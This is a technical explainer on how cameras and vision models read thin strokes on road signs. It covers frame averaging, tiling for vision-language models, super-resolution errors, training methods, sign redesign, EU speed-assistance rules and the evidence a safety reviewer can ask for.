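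Frame averaging can get around the limit on exposure time. The camera takes many short exposures, and software shifts each one to follow the moving object before adding them. *Detection of a faint fast-moving near-Earth asteroid using synthetic tracking technique* (2014) describes combining 960 frames this way. In the combined image, the asteroid was only 4% wider than a star.

Splitting a long exposure into short ones increases the total read noise, because the camera adds some each time it reads out a frame. Suppose a pixel collects 100 electrons in total and each readout adds noise of 3 electrons. One long exposure has a variance of 100 + 9 = 109, while ten short ones have a total variance of 100 + 90 = 190, which makes the noise 32% higher. With 2,500 electrons, the difference is less than 2%. *Quanta Burst Photography* (2020) therefore uses the smallest number of frames that keeps the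 motion blur in each one below a threshold, such as one pixel.

Averaging misaligned frames adds blur. With a typical alignment error of half a pixel, a one-pixel line keeps about 68% of its contrast in the average. With an error of one pixel, it keeps 38%. The software also has to rescale the frames as well as shift them, because a road sign grows in the image as the car approaches. The example sign grows from 20 to 24 pixels over ten frames taken at 30 per second, starting 50 m away. Averaging doesn't remove dirt on the lens or fixed patterns in the sensor, because they recur in every frame.

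Software can also combine what a model reads in each frame. Number-plate readers do this, and the *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026) supplies five consecutive low-resolution frames of each plate. For another contest, in *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble*, Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan (2026) rank ten frames by sharpness, enlarge the best five and a fused version of them, and have two text readers vote on each character. Their sharpness measure also rises with noise, so in the dark it could rank a noisy frame above a clear one.

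The system leaves a character blank if its confidence is below 0.33. The contest gives two points for a correct character, deducts one for a wrong character and gives none for a blank, so a guess gains points on average when its chance of being right exceeds one third. A system that reads road signs needs a much higher cut-off. If a wrong speed limit does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, certain.

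### Combining short and long exposures

*Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues, 2022) uses several exposures of the same scene instead of choosing one. The short exposures are sharp but noisy, and the long ones are less noisy but blurred. The researchers train a single network on all of them and penalise it when its internal responses to an exposure differ from its responses to a clean image of the scene. After training, they run the network on each exposure separately and average the predictions.

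They simulated darkness and motion in three collections of pictures. The table shows detection scores out of 100.

| Input | REDS | Cityscapes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single exposure | 30.2 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Four short exposures | 30.8 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| Two different exposures | 33.8 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| Four different exposures | 36.2 | 21.0 | 24.7 |
| Small objects, best single exposure | 20.3 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
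| Small objects, four different exposures | 14.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 |

The combination beat even the best single exposure, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, something a camera in use could not do. Four short exposures helped only slightly, so most of the gain comes from using different exposures rather than from having more pictures.

Scores for small objects rose on Cityscapes and COCO but fell by almost a third on REDS, a set of high-speed videos. The REDS figures are less reliable, because the test had only 270 pictures, which were labeled by another detector rather than by people. But the drop is plausible, because a long exposure may erase a small moving object, and the prediction from that exposure counts as much as the others in the average. A system that reads thin strokes may need to give short exposures more weight when the sign is moving fast.

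Four exposures take four times as much computation as one, although a computer can process them in parallel. Goyal and colleagues suggest using a single exposure by day and several at night. In their trial with real scenes, they used four cameras mounted together. This setup suits distant scenes better than near ones because each camera has a slightly different viewpoint.

### Cropping and tiling

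If the camera's picture contains the marking but the model's input doesn't, the easiest remedy is to crop the region from the original. If the small object's position is unknown, the system can split the whole picture into tiles instead. Shi and colleagues studied when tiling helps and when it does harm, using about 187,000 requests to 12 vision-language models. The models had to find every copy of a given symbol or object in drawings, floor plans, photographs and artificial pictures.

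Their main measure, S, is the number of tokens that an object spans per side:

S = object size in the original × scale / token width

The scale is the size of the picture the model receives relative to the original. A user can calculate S in advance from the picture's size and the service's published rules. Shi and colleagues recommend an S of at least 1.5, which is above the level at which any of their models found half the objects.

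Their procedure calculates S for the whole picture and, if S is below 1.5, enlarges the picture until S reaches 1.5. It then cuts the picture into the largest tiles that the token limit allows, with neighbouring tiles overlapping by the width of one object. Without an overlap, the borders of a two-by-two split cut through 9 to 19% of the objects.

When a picture is split into tiles, no tile should show an object at a smaller S than the whole picture does. One common recipe can break this rule because it rescales every picture until its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles of 1,024 pixels. On a very large drawing, the recipe raised S from 0.40 to about 1.4. On a smaller drawing, it lowered S from 2.86 to 1.40, and the share of symbols GPT-5.4 found fell from 100% to 75%. Where the symbols were already large, the recipe lowered recall in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data,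 and 12 of those drops were statistically significant.

The table shows average recall for the procedure that never zooms out. The last two columns show the number of input tokens it used, divided by the number used by a request with the whole picture.

| Model | Drawings, whole → split | Floor plans, whole → split | Token cost, drawings | Token cost, floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
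| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.43 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 → 0.56 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 6.1 | 3.5 |

Recall rose most for Gemini 3.8 on drawings, from 0.62 to 0.90. Recall rose by a statistically significant amount in five of the ten comparisons: both for Gemini 3.8, both for Qwen3-VL, and the one for Gemini 4 on drawings. GPT-6.1 already found nearly every symbol in the whole drawings, so using 8.6 times the tokens barely improved its recall.

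Shi and colleagues prove that this kind of split can't lower expected recall, as long as the model does no worse with more tokens per object or with less content per request. In a controlled test of eight models, 24 of 40 comparisons significantly supported the theory's predictions and none significantly contradicted them. The assumption failed for some OpenAI models when the researchers sent them larger pictures than usual. With GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, for example, a score that combines recall and precision dropped from 0.89 to 0.33. It is therefore worth trying a few pictures at two sizes before relying on a high-resolution mode.

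A safe split isn't always the best one. On floor plans, the 44-pixel recipe found more objects than the procedure, by 0.13 for Gemini 3.8 and 0.11 for Qwen3-VL, probably because its smaller tiles left less to search in each request. Some models can also choose their own crops. GPT-5.6 scored 0.97 on full drawings when it could zoom in on its own and 0.91 with tiles. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL did badly when choosing their own crops because they often failed to convert positions in a crop back to positions in the full drawing.

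An S of 1.5 applies to whole symbols and is too low for a thin stroke inside one. With tokens 28 pixels wide, a sign at that S spans 42 pixels, and its 10 mm stroke is only 0.7 pixels wide. Making the stroke two pixels wide requires an S of about 4.3. Because the number of tokens grows with the square of S, tiling the whole picture at that scale takes about eight times as many tokens as at an S of 1.5.

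Finding the sign first and showing the model only a crop around it takes far fewer tokens than showing the whole frame. At 50 m, the example sign is 20 pixels wide in a frame of 1,920 by 1,080, and showing the whole frame at an S of 1.5 takes at least 11,700 tokens. A crop 40 pixels wide around the sign needs only nine tokens at the same scale. This works only if the detector finds the sign and the crop isn't too tight.

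### Denoising and super-resolution

Denoising software is meant to remove noise from a picture, and super-resolution software produces a larger picture with finer detail. Neither can add information about the marking, because both compute their output from the recorded pixels, and an ideal observer with those pixels could run the same software. If a 3 and an 8 produce identical pixels, the software has no basis for drawing them differently.

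Super-resolution software draws on knowledge from its training pictures, such as what letters usually look like, but this is knowledge of letters in general, not of the letter on a particular sign. *DetailScale-SR* (2026), a method for restoring badly degraded pictures, takes the text as a prompt because the pixels alone can't determine some characters. This suits a poster whose wording someone knows, but it is useless for finding out what a sign says.

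Processing a picture can still help a particular model, because no real model uses its pixels perfectly. Denoising may make the picture look more like those the model trained on. Enlarging it spreads the marking over more tokens, and Ge and colleagues corrected many errors this way by enlarging pictures that had already been shrunk.

Software can erase a rare stroke or invent a common one, because it resolves doubtful pixels in favour of what is common. Suppose a stroke has a d′ of 3 and appears in one of every 1,000 training pictures. When the stroke is present, typical pixels are about 90 times more probable with it than without it, but the stroke is so rare that the chance it is present is still only about 8%. Software that minimises the average squared pixel error should then draw the stroke at 8% of its true contrast, which nearly erases it. If the stroke instead appears in 999 of every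 1,000 training pictures but is missing from this sign, the same calculation gives a 92% chance that it is present. Software that always draws a sharp, plausible picture would then usually add the missing stroke.

Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *LPLC*, applied three super-resolution programs to 11,027 number plates photographed by Brazilian traffic cameras. They compared how many characters a plate reader got right before and after.

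| Program | Read better | No change | Read worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-ESRGAN | 647 | 8,435 | 1,945 |
| LCOFL-GAN | 314 | 972 | 9,741 |
| LPSRGAN | 251 | 588 | 10,188 |

Real-ESRGAN, a general-purpose program, worsened three times as many readings as it improved. The two programs designed for number plates did far worse, and LCOFL-GAN drew characters that were not on the originals. The researchers conclude that such programs perform poorly on pictures unlike their training data.

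Wojcik and colleagues recommend processing only the plates that need it. But Real-ESRGAN harmed the plates they had rated "poor" most often. It made 59% of them harder to read and 9% easier, while it harmed only 4% of the "perfect" plates. Changing the reader helped much more. Without any processing, the original reader got 30% of the poor plates completely right, and another reader, PARSeq-tiny, got 72%. The researchers had used PARSeq-tiny to help check their labels, which may have inflated its score, but the gap is large. Much of the detail that the original reader missed was therefore already in the unprocessed images.

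Results are more favourable for ordinary text in photographs. In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested super-resolution programs on 847 real pictures. For every 100 words in the pictures, a text reader reported about 22 correctly and 10 incorrectly after plain enlargement. With TeReDiff, a program designed for pictures with text, it reported about 42 correctly and 37 incorrectly. The share of reported words that were right fell from 69% to 53%.

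Hu and colleagues sharpen text only where the result is likely to be reliable. A detector flags words that the program seems to have added, and the software shifts those regions towards a plainer enlargement. This kept the share of words read at 42% and cut the number of wrong words from 37 to 17. Shifting all text towards the plainer enlargement lowered the share of words read to 38%.

For the smallest quarter of the text, the remedy raised the share of reported words that were right from 15% to 36.5%, so most reported words were still wrong. A system that reads small text on signs should read both the original crop and the processed one, and treat a disagreement between the two readings as a warning.

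Denoising gave little benefit in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, even though they retrained the detector on the denoised pictures. BM3D, an established method that compares similar small patches, raised the REDS score from 30.2 to 30.3. MPRNet, a neural network, lowered it to 25.7. Deblurring barely changed the scores on REDS and Cityscapes, but it cut the COCO score from 21.3 to 12.4. The researchers explain that the pictures were also noisy, and deblurring programs aren't built to handle noise.

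### Training

If the marking is clear in the model's input but the corruption around it causes errors, training on corrupted pictures is usually the first thing to try. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, a detector trained only on clean pictures scored 3.4 on dark, blurred COCO pictures, while one trained on both clean and corrupted pictures scored 21.3. For small objects, the score rose from 0.2 to 6.6. On REDS, where the researchers had simulated the blur differently, the same detectors' score for small objects rose only from 18.0 to 20.3.

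Training with noise can lower accuracy on clean pictures, although Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a square, largely avoided this. It can also make a model neglect small markings, which is the problem it was meant to fix. By the earlier formula, a linear model keeps half of a marking's weight if the marking's d′ in the training pictures is 2, and 86% if it is 5. A developer can therefore calculate d′ for each corrupted picture and either leave out those in which the marking has practically disappeared or label them "can't tell", so that the model learns to decline instead of guessing from the rest of the sign.

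Developers with few distorted pictures can retrain part of the network. In *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019) compare each filter's responses to clean and distorted pictures, then retrain only the filters whose responses differ most. On small photographs with blur or noise, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. With few noisy examples, it also did better than retraining whole layers. The method may not work as well for fine markings, because the photographs showed animals and vehicles, and a filter may respond differently to a blurred stroke only because the stroke has faded.

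Smoothing before striding helps if the network's first layers lose a stroke in some positions and keep it in others. Suppose a stroke has a d′ of 5 in the input. Without smoothing, a stride of two preserves the stroke completely in half the positions and loses it in the other half, so an observer with only that output is wrong 25% of the time. With the smoothing filter from the earlier example, d′ is about 4.2 or 2.7, depending on the position, and the error rate falls to about 5%. A real network has many filters and loses less without smoothing, so it will gain less. The later layers also need retraining because they were trained on unsmoothed responses. A stride of one keeps every response but quadruples the computation in later layers.

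When the model ignores a marking that is clear in its input, the training set needs more pictures in which the marking alone decides the answer. A developer can make these as in the test described earlier, by drawing two signs that differ in one stroke on the same photograph, but should use photographs that are not in the test. Because the large shapes are the same in both pictures, each pair pushes the network to use the stroke. In the linear model analysed by Lim and colleagues, a feature found in 1% of the pictures kept 21% of its influence. If extra examples raise the proportion of pictures with the feature to 10%, it keeps 73%.

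The argument for these pairs comes from theory and simple models, so a developer should check the result by erasing the stroke from new pictures. The network might have learned to spot traces of the editing instead of the stroke. The extra pairs also make a rare sign look common, which causes false alarms unless the developer adjusts the cut-off to the sign's real frequency.

### Changing the sign

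A bolder marking helps every camera and every model. While a stroke is thinner than a pixel, doubling its width roughly doubles its d′. In poor light at 100 m, widening the example stroke from 10 to 20 mm raises d′ from 1.3 to 2.6, and the ideal observer's error rate falls from 26% to 10%. Doubling the width also increases the distance at which the stroke reaches a given d′ by about 60%.

Thicker strokes need enough space between them. Widening the stripes of a crossing by shrinking the gaps makes the pattern harder to resolve. When stripes take up three quarters of each repeat, the part of the pattern that best survives blur is 29% weaker than with equal stripes and gaps. Fewer, larger stripes work better. With stripes and gaps of 20 mm instead of 10 mm, the example camera can separate them from 33 m away rather than 17 m. Thicker strokes would also narrow the openings of a 3, so those openings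 need to be kept wide too.

Glare can also hide black strokes on reflective sheeting. At night, headlights can make the white sheeting brighter than the sensor's maximum. The lens spreads some of this light over the black stroke, and every pixel that reaches the maximum records plain white. With the example camera's blur, a black stroke one pixel wide vanishes when the sheeting reaches about 2.1 times the maximum, and a stroke two pixels wide vanishes at about 6.5 times. No later processing can recover a lost stroke, but a shorter exposure prevents the loss, which is another reason to take both a short and a long exposure.

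In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) used software to design seven types of sign, using Maletzky and colleagues' method for making pictures. For each type, the software chose between the original pictogram and five alternatives, then adjusted its colour while training the classifier.

They aimed to resist adversarial changes rather than noise or blur. The table compares two ResNet-18s trained in the same way to resist such attacks, one on the original signs and the other on the new signs.

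| Attack | Accuracy under attack, original → new | Accuracy without attack, original → new |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | 49.3% → 74.4% | 87.8% → 93.5% |
| Stickers covering about 5% of the picture | 67.5% → 83.9% | 95.8% → 97.1% |

The gain under attack reached 25 percentage points. The pictures without an attack still had random damage such as noise and motion blur, so the smaller gains in the last column suggest that design can also help with ordinary corruption. But the software did not choose thicker strokes. Colour contributed more than the choice of pictogram, and a distinctive colour identifies a sign without making its strokes easier to read. Colour also helps less at night, when cameras record it poorly.

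People could still read the new signs. In a study with 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% for the original signs, 90% for the design that resisted changes to every pixel, and 93% for the one that resisted stickers. Participants saw a key to the signs beforehand, so the study doesn't show how well drivers would understand an unfamiliar sign on the road.

Redesigning the signs is the slowest remedy, because authorities have to change the standard and replace the existing signs. Old and new designs would both be on the roads for years. Maletzky and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on designs they hadn't seen in training, so developers would have to train on both designs before the first new sign went up.

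## Judging a road-sign reader for safety

A misread stroke can be harmless in one car and dangerous in another. If a system only shows the speed limit on the dashboard, the driver can ignore a wrong one. If the cruise control uses the reading to set the car's speed, the car may speed up or brake before anyone notices the mistake. A safety review therefore has to check what the car does with each reading as well as how often the reading is wrong.

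### Ranking markings by the harm they can cause

The table ranks fine markings for a passenger car whose cruise control follows the signs.

| Rank | Fine marking | Dangerous misreading | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Openings in a speed digit | 30 read as 80 | The car speeds up where people may be crossing |
| 2 | Bars that end a restriction | Dirt makes a new limit look like the end of one | The car returns to a higher default limit |
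| 3 | Hours or vehicle type on a supplementary plate | "22–6 h" read as "22–5 h" | The car ignores the limit for an hour |
| 4 | Comma in a weight limit | 2,4t read as 24t | Usually nothing for a car |
| 5 | Details of a warning pictogram | Pedestrian crossing read as cyclist crossing | The driver gets the wrong warning but still has reason to slow down |

For a heavy lorry, the weight limit is the most important sign to read correctly, because a wrong reading could send the lorry onto a bridge that can't carry it.

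The direction of an error matters too, because reading 30 as 80 is more dangerous than reading 80 as 30. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 5 m to stop from 30 km/h and 35 m from 80 km/h, not counting the distance it travels while the driver reacts. Reading 80 as 30 causes needless braking, which annoys the driver and may surprise the one behind. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, makes the same distinction in *On-road driving*, calling overestimated limits dangerous and underestimated ones frustrating. The system should therefore require more certainty to act on an 80 than on a 30.

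### Missed signs, wrong readings and admitted failures

When a system misses a sign, it usually keeps showing the previous limit. A car that misses the sign at the start of a 60 km/h zone may go on displaying 100 without warning the driver, just as if it had misread the 60 as 100. Tests on cropped pictures can't reveal missed signs, because someone has already found the sign for the model.

A road-sign reader is safer if it warns the driver when it can't read a sign than if it fails silently, because the warning prompts the driver to look. But it can only give that warning if it has detected the sign.

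The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets rules for intelligent speed assistance, which displays the speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or tries to slow the car. In certain circumstances where the system has no limit to show, it must give a dedicated signal, and any limit it assumes must have a question mark beside it. A separate warning covers failures such as a blocked camera, but not temporary sun glare. Neither signal alerts the driver when the system misreads a sign with high confidence.

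A review should count signs the system misreads separately from signs it declines to read. Two systems may each read 95% of signs correctly, but they are not equally safe if one misreads the remaining 5% and the other declines to read most of them.

### The distance budget

A camera has only a short stretch of road in which to read a thin stroke. The stretch begins where the stroke becomes wide enough in the image and ends where the sign leaves the camera's view. The time available is

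(focal length × stroke width / pixels needed − sideways distance / tan(half the angle of view)) / speed

with the focal length in pixels, the widths and distances in metres, and the speed in metres per second.

The example camera has a focal length of 1,663 pixels, so a 10 mm stroke appears one pixel wide at 16.6 m. A sign 3 m to the side leaves the camera's 60-degree view when it is 5.2 m ahead. At 100 km/h, the car covers the 11.4 m between these points in 0.41 seconds, or about 12 frames at 30 frames per second.

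Real lettering can have strokes of similar width. British sign designers use a unit called the stroke width, which is a quarter of the height of a lower-case x and approximates the width of the letters' strokes. Lettering with an x 50 mm tall therefore has strokes about 12.5 mm wide. The table also includes a 30 mm stroke, as an example of the strokes in a large speed digit.

| Stroke width | Angle of view | One pixel wide at | Sign leaves view at | Time at 100 km/h | Frames |
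|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 60° | 16.6 m | 5.2 m | 0.41 s | 12 |
| 10 mm | 30° | 35.8 m | 11.2 m | 0.89 s | 27 |
| 12.5 mm | 60° | 20.8 m | 5.2 m | 0.56 s | 17 |
| 12.5 mm | 30° | 44.8 m | 11.2 m | 1.21 s | 36 |
| 30 mm | 60° | 49.9 m | 5.2 m | 1.61 s | 48 |

One pixel is only a convenient threshold. If a model needs two, the 10 mm stroke is wide enough only within 8.3 m, which leaves the wide camera three usable frames.

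The last frames show the sign at its largest, but they also have the most motion blur. With a 5-millisecond exposure, an upright 10 mm stroke moves sideways by 2.5 times its width at 16.6 m and by eight times its width at 5.2 m. A 1-millisecond exposure cuts these figures to 0.5 and 1.6, but may collect too little light in the dark.

The EU regulation only requires a system to read signs that are in unobstructed view for at least one second. At 100 km/h, if that second ends when the sign leaves the wide camera's view, it begins when the sign is 33 m away and the 10 mm stroke is half a pixel wide. A sign can therefore meet the condition even if its thinnest stroke is at least one pixel wide for less than half of that second.

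### Why 12 frames are not 12 chances

Combining frames reduces sensor noise, but dirt on the sign or windscreen, low sun and poor focus can spoil every frame of an approach. A model that has learned to ignore a thin stroke can also misread the sign in every frame.

Suppose a system misreads 10% of all frames and takes a majority vote over 12 frames of each sign. If the errors were independent, at least seven frames would be wrong for about one sign in 20,000. Suppose instead that 8% of signs have a problem that causes a misreading in every frame, and the remaining errors are scattered among the other signs. The system still misreads 10% of frames, but the vote fails on about one sign in 12. The correlation between errors on the same sign is 0.78, so by the earlier formula for copies of a photograph, the 12 frames are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

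Repeated frames can also make a system far too confident. If each frame favours 80 over 30 by 4 to 1, software that treats 12 frames as independent will calculate odds of nearly 17 million to 1. If all 12 frames contain the same misleading smear, the true odds are still 4 to 1.

Developers can plot the share of signs misread against the number of frames combined. If the errors stop falling after three or four frames, the remaining errors probably come from causes that the frames share, and a faster camera won't fix them.

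### Maps, other sensors and declining to answer

A map can supply a limit when the camera misses a sign, but it may be out of date and is least reliable at roadworks. Suppose the camera reading gives odds of 20 to 1 for a temporary limit of 30 over 80, while the map gives odds of 99 to 1 for 80. Software that multiplies these odds will choose 80 by about 5 to 1 and override a correct reading. It should give the map less weight when the camera detects cones or temporary signs.

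Other sensors can confirm that a sign is there without being able to read it. The main laser scanner on one test vehicle described below has 128 beams spread over 40 degrees vertically. At 20 m, neighbouring beams are on average about 11 cm apart, far too wide a gap to trace a 10 mm stroke. A second camera behind the same windscreen is affected by much of the same dirt and glare. Cars can share their readings, but if they use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

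Declining to answer is a useful fallback only if the system's confidence falls when its picture gets worse. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in five models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. The study added simulated glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstructions to pictures from four sets of driving questions.

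The table shows the effect of glare on 1,117 questions about objects in street scenes. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column shows how often an uncertainty score rated a correct answer as more reliable than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | Calibration error | Correct answer rated more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
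| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5% → 55.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7% → 52.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7% → 55.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6% → 54.9% |

If Qwen's calibration error is all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% under glare, while its accuracy fell by almost 13 percentage points. A rule that made it decline to answer below a fixed confidence would hardly have made it decline more often under glare.

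The study is much weaker evidence about fine markings, because most of its questions evidently didn't depend on thin upright strokes. Its motion blur spread each point over 15 to 34 pixels, which leaves an upright one-pixel stroke with at most 7% of its contrast. Yet this blur lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 0.6 points on the street scenes and 0.5 points on questions from French driving-theory tests.

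Mammen and colleagues also tried emphasising the parts of each picture that a model's attention pointed to. This raised Alpamayo's accuracy on clean driving-theory pictures by 7.4 points but lowered it by 4.1 on a test of estimating distances and directions. A developer therefore has to test any such fix on road signs.

### A sign benchmark and a drive around a campus

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a set of 1.27 million sign pictures, including altered copies, in 454 classes. Unlike *CURE-TSR*, their March benchmark treats speed limits with different numbers as separate classes. They trained 19 models and also tested them on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. If a 60 cm sign fills such a crop, a 10 mm stroke is less than half a pixel wide.

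The last column of the table averages the share of signs recognised in each class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Model | Accuracy, all pictures | Accuracy, small crops | Average over classes, small crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.1% | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| MAE | 91.6% | 83.3% | 75.9% |

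CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, was the most accurate, but its error rate rose from 4.7% to 6.9% on small crops. Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained from text helps make up for missing visual detail, although they note elsewhere that the models also differ in design and training data. As with super-resolution, a model can't use such knowledge to determine whether a particular sign shows 30 or 80.

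The averages don't show which signs the models confused. The models received images already cropped to the sign and had to choose a class, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would miss a sign or report that they can't read one. Zhao and colleagues kept each picture and its altered copies on the same side of the split between training and test data, but they don't mention doing the same for different photographs of one physical sign. One of their sources, a German benchmark, contains many frames of the same signs. If such frames ended up on both sides, the test was easier than reading a new sign on the road.

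Speed also limits which models a car can use. On a powerful desktop graphics card, CLIP processed 294 pictures per second, LLaVA 8, and BLIP-2 4. In the 0.41 seconds available for the 10 mm stroke, LLaVA could process about three frames and BLIP-2 one or two.

In their field experiment, Zhao and colleagues drove a test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads. CLIP classified the signs, a laser scanner helped to place them on a map, and LLaVA wrote out the rule that each sign imposes. The resulting map has 34 signs, but the researchers report no accuracy figure. Even if all 34 were read correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. At least two of the parking signs also carry an instruction in Chinese to park facing outwards. LLaVA's rules for them omit it, and a check of the class labels alone could miss that omission.

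More direct evidence comes from *Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* (2026), which tested the detector YOLOv8 on road video with simulated rain and snow. YOLOv8 detected high-contrast signs with distinctive shapes more reliably than signs with fine details or low colour contrast. However, signs also differ in size, shape and colour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thin strokes.

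### Speed assistance in production cars

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars over 4,500 miles of varied roads. For each car, it calculated the share of the distance driven with the correct speed limit displayed, which is the measure in the EU rules, and the share of limit changes displayed correctly. The figures come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

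| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

Long stretches with an unchanged limit raise a sign reader's score when accuracy is measured by distance. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of limit changes but over only 8.7% of the distance. If those errors account for all of that 8.7%, they covered, on average, about a third of the average distance between changes. But a correct reading often matters most where a new limit starts, such as at the entrance to a village.

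According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the errors at limit changes included wrong readings and missed changes, and the test allowed each system up to two seconds to respond. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, such as 15 and 100 mph. A list of legal limits would catch these errors, but not a 30 misread as an 80 in a country that uses both.

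The results don't show how many errors came from fine markings. Thatcham's chief engineer told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled with LED signs and weaker map data in the countryside. He also said the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but much larger errors. The car with the fewest errors therefore isn't necessarily the safest, and reviewers need to know the size of each error as well as the count.

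Euro NCAP has expanded its own road tests, which used a 100 km route until 2025. Autocar reports that the new programme covers about 1,200 miles (1,900 km) in at least three countries. Euro NCAP's technical manager told What Car? in *2026 car safety update* that the organisation now measures accuracy itself instead of relying on manufacturers' claims.

### What the rules require

Under the EU regulation, as amended in 2023, a speed-assistance system must determine the limit within two seconds of the car passing a sign, or within 10 m at speeds below 20 km/h. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 m in two seconds. In a test drive of up to 400 km, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types.

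These requirements apply only to signs in good condition. The sign must meet national standards and be free of significant damage, including fading and poor reflectivity. Nothing may cover any part of it, and the weather must not affect its visibility. The requirements cover night driving but not direct blinding sunlight. The regulation also has a general requirement that systems be designed to avoid or minimise errors in real driving, but it sets no pass mark for worn signs.

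Worn signs may be common, so a test restricted to signs in good condition could leave out a sizeable share of those on real roads. In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) estimated the reflectivity of 462 signs in Columbia, Missouri, from laser-scanner measurements. Their method flagged 68 of them (15%) as needing immediate replacement, though this estimate covers only one city.

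The road test is also a weak test of performance in the dark, when sensor noise is strongest, because only 15% of the distance has to be driven in the dark. A system that made no mistakes in daylight could show the wrong limit for two thirds of the dark distance and still reach 90% overall.

Separate tests check whether the system can read individual signs. The examiners choose at least three signs with different speed limits, and these signs must not be in the car's map data. The system has to read all of them correctly, and the manufacturer documents that it can read the rest. Three correct readings are weak statistical evidence, because a system that reads only 37% of signs correctly would still pass about one time in 20.

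The regulation includes signs whose meaning depends on thin bars, such as a crossed-out number that ends a speed limit. The examiners test at least three signs that cancel a limit or imply one without showing a number. The European Commission's *Catalogue of road signs* (2021) lists the speed a system should return for each sign and each of six vehicle classes.

The approval rules let a system ignore many conditions on supplementary plates, including time of day, weather and whether the vehicle is towing a trailer. When it ignores them, it must assume the most common condition. A car can therefore meet the rules without reading a time plate such as "22–6 h", so approval is not evidence that it can read small print.

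Two other documents cover parts of the problem that the speed-assistance rules leave open. Under a 2019 amendment to the EU directive on road-infrastructure safety, member states must consider whether driver-assistance systems, as well as people, can read their signs, but the amendment sets no minimum stroke width. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a clean, working camera can't resolve a comma in the dark. Developers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no accuracy target for reading signs.

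### Evidence to ask for

A reviewer can ask the developer for the following evidence.

| Evidence | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Pairs of signs that differ only in a fine marking, with the harm each confusion could cause | The developer lists only classes and an average accuracy |
| A distance budget for each pair, with the real lens, exposure and processing speed | The stroke becomes readable only at speeds below those common on the road |
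| Errors per sign, in each direction, by day and by night | The figures count frames or combine day and night |
| Separate counts of missed, wrong and declined signs | The accuracy figure leaves out missed or declined signs |
| Results with the map switched off, and at roadworks where the map is wrong | All the tests used a correct map |
| Results on worn and dirty signs | All the signs were new |
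| Erasure tests showing that the model uses the marking | The only evidence is a heatmap |
| New results after each software update | The tested version is no longer in use |

The last request matters for years, because the EU regulation requires manufacturers to keep a system reliable for at least 14 years after the car leaves the factory, but requires free map updates for only seven.

The number of different signs in the test also matters. To show with 95% confidence that a system misreads fewer than one sign in 1,000, the system must read about 3,000 independent signs without error. Repeated drives past the same 100 signs still test only 100 independent signs. Few road tests will include 3,000 axle-weight signs, so evidence about the comma in "2,4t" has to come mainly from edited photographs, with a smaller set of real signs to check that the edited ones are realistic.
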